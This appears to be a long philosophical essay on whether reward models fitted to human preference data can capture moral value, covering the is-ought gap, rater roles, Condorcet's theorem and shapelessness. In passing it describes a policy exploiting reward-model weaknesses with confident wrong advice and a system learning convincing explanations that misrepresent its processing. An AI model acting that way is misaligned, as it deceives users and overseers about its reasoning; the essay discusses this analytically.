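# Whether a learned reward model can capture moral value from descriptive feedback

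## Reward models, descriptive data and what it would mean to capture moral value

A reward model is a neural network that gives each output of an AI system a single score. Developers fit it to human feedback, most often records of which of two answers people chose, and then use its scores to train another model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the early 2020s it became the central method for turning a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Developers also hope to instil moral qualities this way, such as honesty and care about harm. But the feedback records only what people chose, rated or described. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether a network can learn from it what is good or right, or only what people tend to call good or right.

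### From comparisons to a score

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimizing the policy (the model being trained). It traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they do.

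Suppose a user tells a language model that a friend has finished a novel after six years of work and wants an honest opinion of it. The novel is bad, and the user asks what to tell her. The model produces two answers. Answer *a* advises telling the friend the truth kindly, and answer *b* advises praising the book. Human raters, also called "annotators" or "labelers", read both and pick one. Developers ask for a choice because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Choices like this one, collected over a great many prompts, make up the preference data used for training.

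The network that learns from these comparisons usually starts as a language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model still turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smallest version of LLaMA, a model that Meta released in 2023), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of that list. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, describes a scorer built this way from a model with 72 billion parameters. The scorer gave better results after one pass through the comparisons than after several.

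What ties the scores to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers, then

P(a chosen over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

When the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as *a*'s score rises above *b*'s. Fitting the network means adjusting its weights to make the raters' choices across the dataset as probable as possible.

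If 75% of raters in the novel example choose the truthful answer, the formula has to return 0.75. That requires exp(−(r_a − r_b)) to equal 1/3, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. A 90% majority would need a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the 75% split, and so do 101.1 and 100, or −3.9 and −5, because a constant added to both scores cancels out in the subtraction.

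The scale therefore has no natural zero. A positive score does not mean that an answer is good; a higher score means that raters would more probably choose it over the alternative, and if both answers had advised a lie, one of them would still have come out ahead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy. Its advice is to test the network on comparisons held back from training and on the behaviour it produces downstream, and not to read the raw score as an absolute quantity. (Preference data leave a good deal else undetermined, as several formal results show.)

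In the last step, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers subtract a penalty when the policy drifts too far from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that the learned score is imperfect, so a policy optimised without this constraint may exploit the score's weaknesses without getting any better. In the example, a gap of 1.1 pushes the policy towards advising candour on this prompt and on others that the network represents similarly.

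Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but this makes little difference to the moral question. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne applies nearly all of his analysis to both approaches, since both rest on the same human judgments.

### What counts as descriptive feedback

The raters in the example only picked the better answer, but other designs call for an explicit moral judgment. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a reward model for self-driving cars in which raters compare two driving sequences and choose the one with the more ethically appropriate actions. Each sequence's score is the sum of the scores of its steps, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the two sequences' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one over the other.

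Each of those raters delivers a moral verdict, a judgment that an act is right or wrong, or better or worse than another. The dataset records only which sequence the rater picked from each pair, and that record is accurate whether or not the rater judged well. Preference data are descriptive in the sense that they record facts, including facts about people's evaluations, without implying that the evaluations are correct. Much of the dispute depends on this seemingly small difference between a verdict and the record of a verdict.

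Researchers also use "descriptive" for factual labels on items. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. One group of participants answered factual questions about each item, such as whether a dog was large or a meal was high in sugar. Their answers are descriptive labels. These participants never saw the code, and the researchers later counted an item as a violation if it had any prohibited feature. A second group read the code and judged directly whether each item broke it, which gives normative labels. People can disagree about a descriptive label, such as whether a dog is large, but the question does not ask for approval or blame. For the advice about the novel, descriptive labels might record whether an answer recommends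 saying something false, or whether it mentions the book's faults.

A third usage comes from research on teaching machines through language, where "descriptive" means almost the reverse. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that has gone to the wrong room. "You should have gone to the living room" is imperative feedback. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is descriptive feedback, because it explains the structure of what the speaker wants. In the paper's experiment, one player collected coloured shapes of hidden value while another, who could see the values, sent advice by chat. Messages such as "I think Yellow is bad" counted as descriptive. Such a message is an evaluation, because it describes the speaker's reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome, and so gives the learner a value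 along with the feature.

Descriptive feedback has advantages. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared it with instructions in a model of mushroom foraging. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, while a description gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue. Instructions earned more when the learner made a single supervised choice. Descriptions overtook them as the number of unsupervised choices grew, because the value of blue also applies to patches of mushrooms that the teacher never saw. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback across ten control tasks, such as making a simulated figure walk. Descriptive feedback, which in their design assigns a value to a group of similar situations, generally did best, though not on every task.

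Both studies started with a known reward function. The teacher in the foraging model knew what each feature was worth, and Metz and colleagues generated their feedback from the known rewards of each task. The results are therefore evidence about how efficiently a learner can acquire a teacher's values, but not about where those values come from or whether they are good.

Written descriptions of what developers want now play a large part in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training them. Anthropic states that post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed at behaviour in line with those values. Rubrics are smaller-scale descriptions that set out explicit, structured criteria for grading an answer. *A Survey on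 Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) contrasts them with the implicit criteria that a language model typically applies when acting as a judge. Some methods reviewed in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) generate a new rubric for every question and use it as the reward.

The philosophical debate mostly concerns factual labels and records of what people prefer or judge. These data don't state a moral standard, so the standard has to come from somewhere else. With a constitution or a rubric, an author has put a standard into words ("be honest even when it is unwelcome"), and one can ask whether the author was right and whether the training worked. But applying a written principle still requires a judgment about what counts as honest in a given case, and Coyne observes that a model draws on the usage and intuitions in its pretraining text for this. Descriptive data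 about how people judge therefore also affect how written principles are applied.

### Predicting, sorting and justifying

The claim that a reward model has captured the moral value of candour between friends could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

The weakest claim is that the model predicts people's verdicts. For example, it gives the truthful answer about the novel a 75% chance of winning, and three in four new raters choose that answer. Researchers can test this on comparisons they kept out of training. They can also check calibration, that is, whether answers to which the model gives a 75% chance win about 75% of the time. None of this depends on the majority being right. If most raters had preferred flattery, a model that favoured flattery would have predicted their choices better.

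A stronger claim is that the model sorts new cases correctly. The friend's novel may have already gone to press, so that criticism can change nothing, or the friend may never have asked for an opinion, or she may be about to resign from her job because of the book. A person of good judgment would not treat these cases alike. A model that captures value in this stronger sense classifies each one correctly, including those that most raters would get wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from human approval rather than a true measure of desirability, so a policy can earn reward by exploiting any difference between what is good and what people rate highly. For example, it can give wrong advice that sounds confident.

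It is also hard to test whether a model sorts cases correctly, because grading it requires an answer key, and for moral cases the key generally consists of more human verdicts, perhaps from people who took longer over them. If the key is wrong about the friend who is resigning from her job, a model that gets the case right is marked wrong. High scores on a moral benchmark are therefore mainly evidence of prediction, and how strongly they support correct sorting depends on how far we trust the people who wrote the key. It is also unsettled whether the facts contain a pattern for a network to find. Some philosophers deny that they do for thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel", even though these philosophers accept supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect.

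The strongest claim is that the model's standard is justified, meaning that there is good reason to judge by it rather than by another. Imagine two reward models, one fitted to raters who prize frankness and the other to raters who prize tact. Each predicts its own raters perfectly and extends their outlook smoothly to new cases, yet the two give opposite advice about the novel. More data of the same kind would refine both models but would not show which standard is justified, at least if purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done (the is-ought gap).

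In practice developers do choose, and Coyne sorts their reasons by the role they give raters. On what he calls the extension model, raters stand in for the designers. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, an early RLHF system, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". On the evidence model, raters provide evidence, either of some fact about the output or of what their community believes. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work here because its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. On the authority model, a representative group of raters has standing to decide, much like a small legislature.

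The same 75% then means different things depending on the raters' role. If they stand in for the designers, the dissenting quarter (or the majority) got the designers' view wrong. If they are witnesses to a fact, the dissent is noise. If they are a sample of public opinion, the split is the finding, and reporting only that candour won loses information. If they have the authority to decide, candour has won the vote, but whether a majority should settle the matter is a further question. The preference data look identical in every case, so whoever trains the model has to supply the interpretation. That interpretation is a normative assumption about what counts as a value, which the trainer does not learn from the data.

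### What there is to capture

How much prediction, sorting and justification differ depends partly on what moral claims are, which is the subject of metaethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. On this view, there is a truth about what to tell the friend, and a reward model can get it right or wrong. A relativist thinks that this truth exists only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group, so a model could capture one group's morality while getting another's wrong. An expressivist thinks that "you ought to tell her" expresses an attitude in favour of telling her rather than a belief about a moral fact, so a model could only capture a pattern of attitudes.

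Relativism in this sense is more than the observation that moralities differ, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes the two. A realist can accept that societies disagree deeply and still hold that some of them are mistaken. A relativist need not think that a few paid raters speak for a group, because the frank raters and the tactful raters could both have misread the practices of the society they share.

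Expressivists hold that moral claims express the speaker's approval or disapproval, which is easy to confuse with reporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives the example of booing, which expresses dislike without saying that the person dislikes anything. On this account, a rater who judges that a friend deserves the truth is doing something closer to cheering, while the dataset entry reports that somebody cheered. Such reports are enough for predicting raters' judgments. Expressivists can still say that a model makes mistakes. Quasi-realists, who are expressivists who defend ordinary moral talk, argue that people are entitled to treat moral judgments as if they were true or false. They can call a model's flattering advice wrong, and doing so expresses their opposition to it.

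## The argument that facts about human judgment cannot settle what is right

The is-ought gap comes from a paragraph in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, Book III, Part I. Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with ordinary claims about God or human affairs, then switch without warning to claims about what ought or ought not to be. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he thinks these writers should explain how a conclusion containing it can be deduced from premises that lack it.

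In the example of the friend's bad novel, 75% of raters chose the answer that recommends telling her the truth. It does not follow that an assistant ought to recommend this, because the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The conclusion would follow if one added a bridge premise, that an assistant ought to recommend whatever most raters choose. But the bridge premise contains an "ought" of its own, and nothing in the preference data supports it. Developers could ask the raters whether they accept the bridge premise. If 90% did, that would be one more fact about raters, and the developers would need a further bridge premise to get from it to what the assistant ought to do.

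Hume still thought morality had something to do with facts about people. In the paragraph before his is-ought passage, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder and find the vice in it. The reader finds motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until they look inward and notice their own disapproval. Hume writes, "It lies in yourself, not in the object." If he is right, records of human approval are a sensible place to look for virtue and vice.

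The ratings would have to record the right sort of approval, though. For Hume, a feeling counts as moral only when it comes from considering a character in general, apart from one's own interests, and people learn to correct for their own position. A diligent servant may inspire warmer feelings than Marcus Brutus does in the history books, yet nobody calls the servant more praiseworthy for that reason. A rater who chooses flattery because a blunt friend once hurt her has not corrected her feeling in this way, and her click can't be told apart from anyone else's.

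### One choice, many meanings

*The Specification Trap* (Austin Spizzirri, December 2025, revised April 2026) applies the is-ought gap to every method that trains an AI system on records of human behaviour. Central to the argument is that the record of a choice is the same whatever the reason for it. Someone who picks one answer over another may be expressing a deep ethical commitment or a passing whim, conforming to what others think, misunderstanding the options, or trying to steer the future system. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of additional behavioural data can resolve this ambiguity, because it lies between what people chose and what they ought to choose.

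This conflates two problems. Whether a choice came from commitment or whim is a fact about the rater, and suitable data can provide evidence about it. Researchers could repeat the comparison a month later, since a whim is less likely to last that long. They could also hide other people's answers to reduce conformity, or test whether the rater understood the options. More comparisons of the same kind would help much less, and formal results show that a person's values cannot be uniquely inferred from behaviour alone. But even if all these checks succeeded, the is-ought gap would remain. If researchers established that everyone who chose candour did so from a considered and lasting commitment to honesty, they would still not have shown that honesty deserves that commitment in this case.

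Spizzirri extends the argument to written constitutions. Their principles are normative, but training only shows the model which outputs count as compliant, so on his account it learns "the surface grammar of compliance" and not what the principles mean. This part of the argument looks weaker, because children also learn what honesty requires from examples and corrections. If examples could never convey a principle, people would not grasp principles either.

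Designers could respond to this argument by assuming a normative framework from the start and using data only to fill in the details, as they do in assistance games. In an assistance game, a machine is designed to maximise a person's utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the person values it. Designers do not give the machine this function. Instead, it starts with probabilities over several candidate functions and revises them based on how the person acts.

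Suppose the machine initially assigns equal probability to the user with the novelist friend caring most about candour and to her caring most about her friend's comfort. She would pick a truthful answer 80% of the time if she cares most about candour, and 30% of the time if she cares most about comfort. If she picks the truthful answer in three similar cases, the probability that she cares most about candour rises to 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.3³), or about 95%.

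The machine has learned something real about her, and its initial uncertainty gave it a reason to ask before acting. But both hypotheses assume that her values take the form of a utility function, and her three choices did not test that assumption. They also did not test whether the machine ought to promote whatever she values. Spizzirri seems right that assistance games move the is-ought gap without crossing it.

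Relocating the gap still helps, because critics can dispute an assumption that a designer has written down. Much of the field does not write it down. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. These percentages are rough. For instance, pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The high figure for utility maximisation is also unsurprising, because the team found the papers by following citations of four works on training with human preferences.

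### Values without a common scale

Spizzirri thinks the assumption of a utility function is false as well as unsupported, and he draws on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue this. Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality, mercy, loyalty and honesty are often incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them all, and that some conflicts between them cannot be resolved without sacrificing something important. On this view, there are no correct weights for people to discover.

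Incommensurability matters for reward models because they score answers on a single scale, where one answer either beats another or equals it. Incommensurable answers are not equal, as a small improvement shows. Suppose a thoughtful person judges that neither answer about the novel is better than the other, and the candid answer is then slightly improved with a useful remark about the second chapter. If the two answers had been exactly equal, the improved one would have to beat the flattering one. Yet the person may well think the improved answer is better than the original candid one but still not better than the flattering one. No assignment of single numbers fits all of these judgments.

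Instead of using a single number, researchers can score honesty and kindness separately, and discard an answer only if some alternative beats it on one score and does at least as well on the other. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement, but an assistant still has to give one answer, and choosing it requires a weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human decision. People face the same problem. Spizzirri proposes a system whose values keep developing through contact with human moral practice. It too would have to act in such cases, and he describes it as a way of living with pluralism, not as a solution. If Berlin was right, a single score cannot fully represent value, but a model could still learn that a kind truth is better than a cruel lie, which is both less honest and less kind.

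### What the gap rules out

The is-ought gap is a claim about deduction. Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), traces it to a principle that eighteenth-century logicians took for granted: the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything missing from the premises. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that this principle needs a small correction. "Most raters chose candour" entails that either most raters chose candour or everybody ought to flatter their friends. That conclusion contains an "ought", but the argument would stay valid if any other claim replaced the one about flattery. The corrected principle is that factual premises never entail a conclusion containing "ought" unless the "ought" claim can be replaced in this way. Pigden regards this as a truism that matters mainly when somebody denies it.

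A reward model generalises from the comparisons in its training data to new ones, rather than deducing its conclusions. A forecaster does the same with past weather, which never entails that it will rain tomorrow. If learning required entailment, forecasting would be impossible too. The gap between facts about human judgment and what is right therefore doesn't prevent a model from predicting what people will choose, because both the evidence and the conclusion are facts about people's choices.

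It also leaves open whether a model could sort new cases correctly, which it might do even if nobody could derive its sorting rule from the data. Spizzirri separately doubts that such success would last, because AI systems change what moral words mean. For example, designers might train a system for transparency, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly, and the system might learn to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect its actual processing. "Transparency" could then mean either explaining clearly or explaining accurately, and the original data cannot distinguish the two. He thinks new preference data would not help, because raters would express their preferences in the old vocabulary. But raters can learn a new distinction, as readers of this example do, so whether retraining can keep up looks like an empirical question.

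The gap does rule out justifying a standard from the data alone, even by induction. A forecaster can check predictions of rain against whether it rains, but anyone who treats raters' choices as inductive evidence of what is right must assume that people's judgments tend to be correct, and can check that assumption only against more judgments. Spizzirri raises a similar objection to moral realism, asking how anyone would know, even if moral facts exist, that a model had tracked them rather than the biases of its sample. He allows that on a realist view alignment becomes a problem of estimation. This is a considerable concession, because statisticians know a good deal about estimating from unreliable reports, provided they can make some assumptions about the people who give them.

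### Whether goodness could be a natural property

Some realists deny that a logical gap between descriptive and moral claims shows that moral facts are separate from natural facts. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which no one could have learned by reflecting on the meaning of "water". Moral naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, the kind that scientific methods can investigate. Many think that people would have to discover which natural facts these are, as they did with water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes several versions of this view.

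Richard Boyd compares goodness to health. Nobody can see health directly and no simple description defines it, but people know a lot about what promotes it (food, water) and what it leads to (energy, a long life), and they recognise it by these signs. Boyd thinks goodness is a complex natural property of the same sort. Honesty and pleasure contribute to it, and human flourishing typically results from it. Nicholas Sturgeon argues that moral facts can explain moral beliefs. On his view, Hitler's evil explains both what he did and why people think he was evil. Sturgeon also rejects the demand to identify goodness in other terms, because it may be a natural property with no name except "goodness".

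Frank Jackson argues for naturalism more deductively. He imagines listing the natural features of every possible wrong act, with N1 standing for all the features of the first act, N2 for those of the second, and so on. By supervenience, any act with one of these sets of features is wrong, so an act is wrong if and only if it has N1, or N2, or one of the others. Jackson also holds that if two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property, so wrongness is this long disjunction. Critics reply that having three sides and having three angles always go together in a figure, yet seem to be different properties. They also doubt that such a long disjunction is a genuine property. If the thesis of shapelessness is true, a reward model would face a further difficulty, because the items on Jackson's list would have no non-evaluative pattern in common for it to learn.

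Boyd's version is the most favorable to reward models. He and other "Cornell realists" hold that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. If goodness regulates how people use "good", then records of what people call good contain evidence about goodness itself, much as records of what people called "water" before modern chemistry were mostly records of H2O. A network that identified this property from people's judgments would have learned about goodness as well as opinion. But it would have to distinguish goodness from other influences on raters' choices, such as a confident tone.

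Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the best-known objection, Moral Twin Earth. *The Rules of "Goodness"* gives a concrete case. Suppose that the property that regulates the use of "good" on Earth is roughly the maximisation of happiness, while on an otherwise similar planet it is acting from duty. The causal theory implies that the word means different things on the two planets, so an Earthling who calls a comforting lie good would not be contradicting a Twin Earthling who denies it. Horgan and Timmons find this incredible, because the two clearly disagree.

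Raters who prize frankness and raters who prize tact could be a small-scale version of the two planets. If different properties regulate "right" in the two groups, each reward model might capture exactly what its own raters mean by the word, and under the causal theory there would be no basis for saying that one group was mistaken about the novel. Some philosophers think that intuitions about imaginary planets are too unstable to prove much. But even naturalists can reject the causal theory. In *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, Brogaard and Slote (2022) argue that Cornell realism fails and defend their own version of naturalism.

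Non-naturalists believe in moral facts but deny that they are natural facts. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that one can grant that something is pleasant, or has any other natural property, and still sensibly ask whether it is good. The water example weakens this argument, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O. Derek Parfit objected instead that moral facts are about what matters, and that no fact about physical structure or causes is about that. David Enoch thinks natural and normative properties are too different to be identical. Naturalists reply that a strong impression of difference isn't an argument. Non-naturalists can still treat raters' intuitions as a guide to moral facts, but it is harder for them than for Sturgeon to explain why those intuitions should be reliable.

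Expressivists answer the naturalist differently. If calling candour right expresses an attitude in its favour, someone could know every natural fact about the case, including which property regulates the word "right", and still have to decide what to favour. Expressivists can also explain the disagreement between the planets: people on both use "good" to praise acts and guide behaviour, and they guide it in different directions. The is-ought gap does not prove expressivism, though. As Pigden argues, the logical principle explains the gap without any help from a theory of moral language. (Premises that never mention whales don't entail anything substantial about whales either, and nobody infers that talk of whales merely expresses attitudes.)

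In Boyd's account of justification, scientists rely on background theories to interpret what they observe, and the theories and observations both gain support from how well they fit together. He thinks moral inquirers may do the same, starting from moral beliefs they already hold. This is a plausible account of how people could justify a moral standard, but it doesn't show that a dataset could provide that justification. The inquirer starts from the belief that cruelty is wrong, while the dataset contains only the fact that some rater judged it wrong. Getting from that record to the belief means accepting the rater's judgment, which requires some view of why it should count.

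### Why a rater's judgment should count

Coyne describes three models of the rater, who may extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence or have the authority to decide. Each model can serve as a bridge premise. The choice of model also affects whom developers should recruit and how they should combine the answers.

| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check quality | How to combine answers |
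|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Which answer fits company policy best? | Agreement with the designers, or between raters | Usually a single majority label |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Usually a single majority label |
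| Evidence of community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement with the designers or between raters | Keep the percentages |
| Authority to decide | A random and representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement with the designers or between raters | By a fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

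OpenAI's researchers screened applicants to label data for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%. This makes sense if the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgment. If the raters had authority, screening them this way would be like a government dismissing legislators who vote against it, so Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority inconsistent. Jury learning fits the authority model better. It models each rater in a dataset separately and lets the developer decide openly which groups should determine the result, and in what proportions.

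Other combinations can work. Designers who only want to track an independent fact should choose raters for their knowledge, not for their agreement with the designers. Evidence and authority can also go together, as the political philosopher David Estlund suggests with the example of juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get at the truth and because jurors are randomly selected. Coyne worries about developers who present their data as the voice of the public or of independent judges while filtering out those who disagree with them. The raters then seem to become responsible for the system's mistakes, although the developers have kept most of the control.

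The appropriate model depends on the question. Coyne recommends treating raters as evidence of a fact when the question is a medication dose, and as evidence of community standards when it is the offensiveness of a song lyric. He thinks designers may follow their own taste about whether a chatbot should sound excited, but he favours giving a representative group the authority to decide politically contested matters. He thinks the evidence model does not apply where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. The votes cannot settle whether advice about the novel is like the dose, the lyric or the contested political question, which is a matter of metaethics.

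### How good a witness is a majority?

The evidence model is most useful to a realist, who can treat alignment as estimation. A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, shows how strong a crowd's evidence can be. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, where each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If the voters are three raters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for a single rater.

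With 101 raters, one adds up the probabilities of 51 or more correct votes:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) p^k (1 − p)^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of 101. At p = 0.6 the sum is about 0.98, so the majority is right far more often than a single rater. At p = 0.45 it is about 0.16, well below a single rater's accuracy, and adding raters lowers it further. With 1,001 raters, the majority would be right on fewer than one question in a thousand.

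The theorem assumes that raters err independently, meaning that, given the right answer, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. Shared culture breaks this assumption. People who grew up together have learned similar lessons about when honesty is rude and what one owes a friend, so when a lesson is mistaken, they all err on the same questions.

Suppose the shared culture is a good guide on 80% of questions, where each rater is right 70% of the time, and a bad guide on the other 20%, where each is right 20% of the time. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6). But a majority of 101 raters is right on nearly every question in the first group and almost none in the second, so it is right about 80% of the time, not the 98% expected if the raters' errors were independent. Adding ten thousand more raters from the same culture would not improve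 on that.

Checking how often raters agree would not expose the problem. In this example, about 70% of raters agree when the majority is right and about 80% agree when it is wrong, so a developer who kept only the questions with the strongest consensus would keep the questions the majority got wrong.

Developers can weaken the raters' independence. Anthropic's early researchers appealed to the wisdom of the crowd, but they also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne says diluted the raters' judgments with the designers' own. Recruiting raters from varied backgrounds should help, since their errors are less likely to coincide. Coyne adds that people in an affected group can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. But variety does not guarantee that the raters are right more than half the time. The calculation also assumes that each rater has a settled judgment to report,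 which some experiments cast doubt on, and that the question has a right answer, which Berlin would deny for some conflicts of value.

Developers also cannot determine p, the probability that a rater is right, from the votes alone. Raters who are right 60% of the time and raters who are right 40% of the time both produce splits of around 60 to 40, but the larger side is usually right in the first case and usually wrong in the second. To find out which kind of raters they have, developers need the right answers to at least some of the questions from a source other than these votes. For moral questions, that means relying on someone's moral judgment.

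## The argument that moral words follow no descriptive pattern

Frank Jackson's list of every possible wrong act relies on supervenience. If it is wrong to praise one bad novel and fine to praise another, some non-moral fact must also differ. For example, the second book may already have gone to press. Most metaethicists accept some version of this. Expressivists can treat it as a rule that anyone who judges two cases differently must also see some non-moral difference between them.

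If the non-moral facts of a case together determine its moral value, as supervenience holds, then there is a function from descriptive facts to moral value, which a neural network might learn to approximate. But a function can exist without being learnable from examples. Some philosophers suspect that the things a moral word such as "cruel" applies to share no real similarity that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. If this thesis, called shapelessness, is true, a network trained only on descriptive facts and moral labels might fit every training case and still have no reliable way to sort new ones.

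The facts that determine a case's value may also lie well outside it. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, distinguishes local supervenience, which compares individual acts or people, from global supervenience, which compares whole possible worlds. She argues that shapelessness fits only the global kind, because any feature of an act's surroundings might change whether the act is tactful. A reward model receives only a prompt and an answer. Two users may type identical words about a friend's novel when only one of the friends is about to resign from her job over it. No function from prompts to answers can then be right for both users, and a learner can at best make as few errors as the prompt allows. This limit is not specific to morality, since a doctor who diagnoses by letter faces it too. It is also separate from shapelessness, which would be a problem even if the prompt contained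 every relevant fact.

### Existence and learnability

Ten yes/no features of a piece of advice, such as whether it contains a falsehood, whether the listener asked for it and whether she can still act on it, can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. If nothing else matters, each combination has one correct verdict, right or wrong. There are 2^1,024 ways to assign verdicts to the combinations, and only one of them gets every combination right.

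A learner now receives the correct verdicts on 100 combinations. Each of the other 924 could be right or wrong, so 2^924 assignments still fit the labels. For any unlabelled combination, exactly half of these assignments make it right and half make it wrong, so the labels give no information about it. Even 1,023 labels would leave the last combination undetermined. Supervenience lets the learner reuse a verdict when a labelled combination recurs, but it doesn't help the learner judge any other combination.

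A learner needs far fewer scores if it assumes that each combination's score is a baseline plus a weighted sum of its features. Eleven are then enough. The combination with no features gives the baseline, the ten combinations with a single feature give the weights, and the learner can calculate the remaining 1,013 scores by addition.

Yes/no verdicts carry less information than scores, but the weighted-sum assumption still helps a great deal. If advice is right whenever its weighted sum passes some threshold, fewer than 2^80 of the 2^1,024 assignments are possible. The learner can predict each new verdict by a majority vote among the weighted-sum rules that fit all the verdicts so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most 79 mistakes across all 1,024 combinations, whatever order they come in. Without the assumption, the assignments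 that fit the verdicts so far split evenly on every new combination, so a majority vote gives no prediction.

Statistical learning theory gives a general form of this point. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, explain that picking the rule with the fewest errors on the data makes sense only if the candidate rules are significantly limited. Without limits, the method allows every possible inference about new cases. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how limited the rules are. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. It is 11 for weighted sums of ten features and 1,024, the total number of feature combinations, for unrestricted rules. If the VC dimension is finite, enough data will very probably lead the learner to a rule that does almost as well as the best candidate.

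The best candidate may still be bad, and weighted sums fail on simple examples. Roberts points out that interrupting someone can be tactful if it saves them from a blunder. Suppose that keeping quiet is tactful when no blunder is coming, interrupting is tactful when one is, and the reverse choices are not. Let *c* be the baseline score, *u* the weight for interrupting and *v* the weight for an approaching blunder. The tactful combinations score *c* and *c* + *u* + *v*, and the others score *c* + *u* and *c* + *v*. Both pairs have the same total, 2*c* + *u* + *v*, so the tactful combinations cannot both pass a threshold that the others both miss.

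Adding a feature for interrupting when a blunder is coming solves this problem. But ten features form 45 such pairs, and a learner that allowed for combinations of every size would have to find 1,024 weights, as many as there are possible cases. Learning therefore depends on whether the learner's assumptions suit the combinations that matter. The dispute over shapelessness is about whether moral words follow any descriptive pattern that such assumptions could suit.

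### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell raised the problem in a 1981 essay, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". He was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who in his view both denied that values are genuine features of the world. As McDowell understood their picture, someone who calls an act cruel is doing two separable things: detecting a value-free feature of the act and having an attitude towards it. Every evaluative word would then have a matching value-free classification. An outsider who did not share the attitude could learn this classification and predict how insiders would use the word.

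McDowell doubted that such a classification must exist. Supervenience requires only that acts with different verdicts also differ in some value-free way. It does not require the acts that people correctly call cruel to form a group that anyone could recognise in value-free terms. However long the outsider's list of cruel acts, there might be no value-free way to group just those acts together, and then she would not know how to apply the word to new cases. A new word for the group might not help, because perhaps only someone who had already mastered "cruel" could learn it.

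Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes an example from the philosopher Margaret Little. It might be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget a guest when sending out party invitations. A spinal tap is not cruel, although it hurts more than being left out of a party. Little thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts share, and why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

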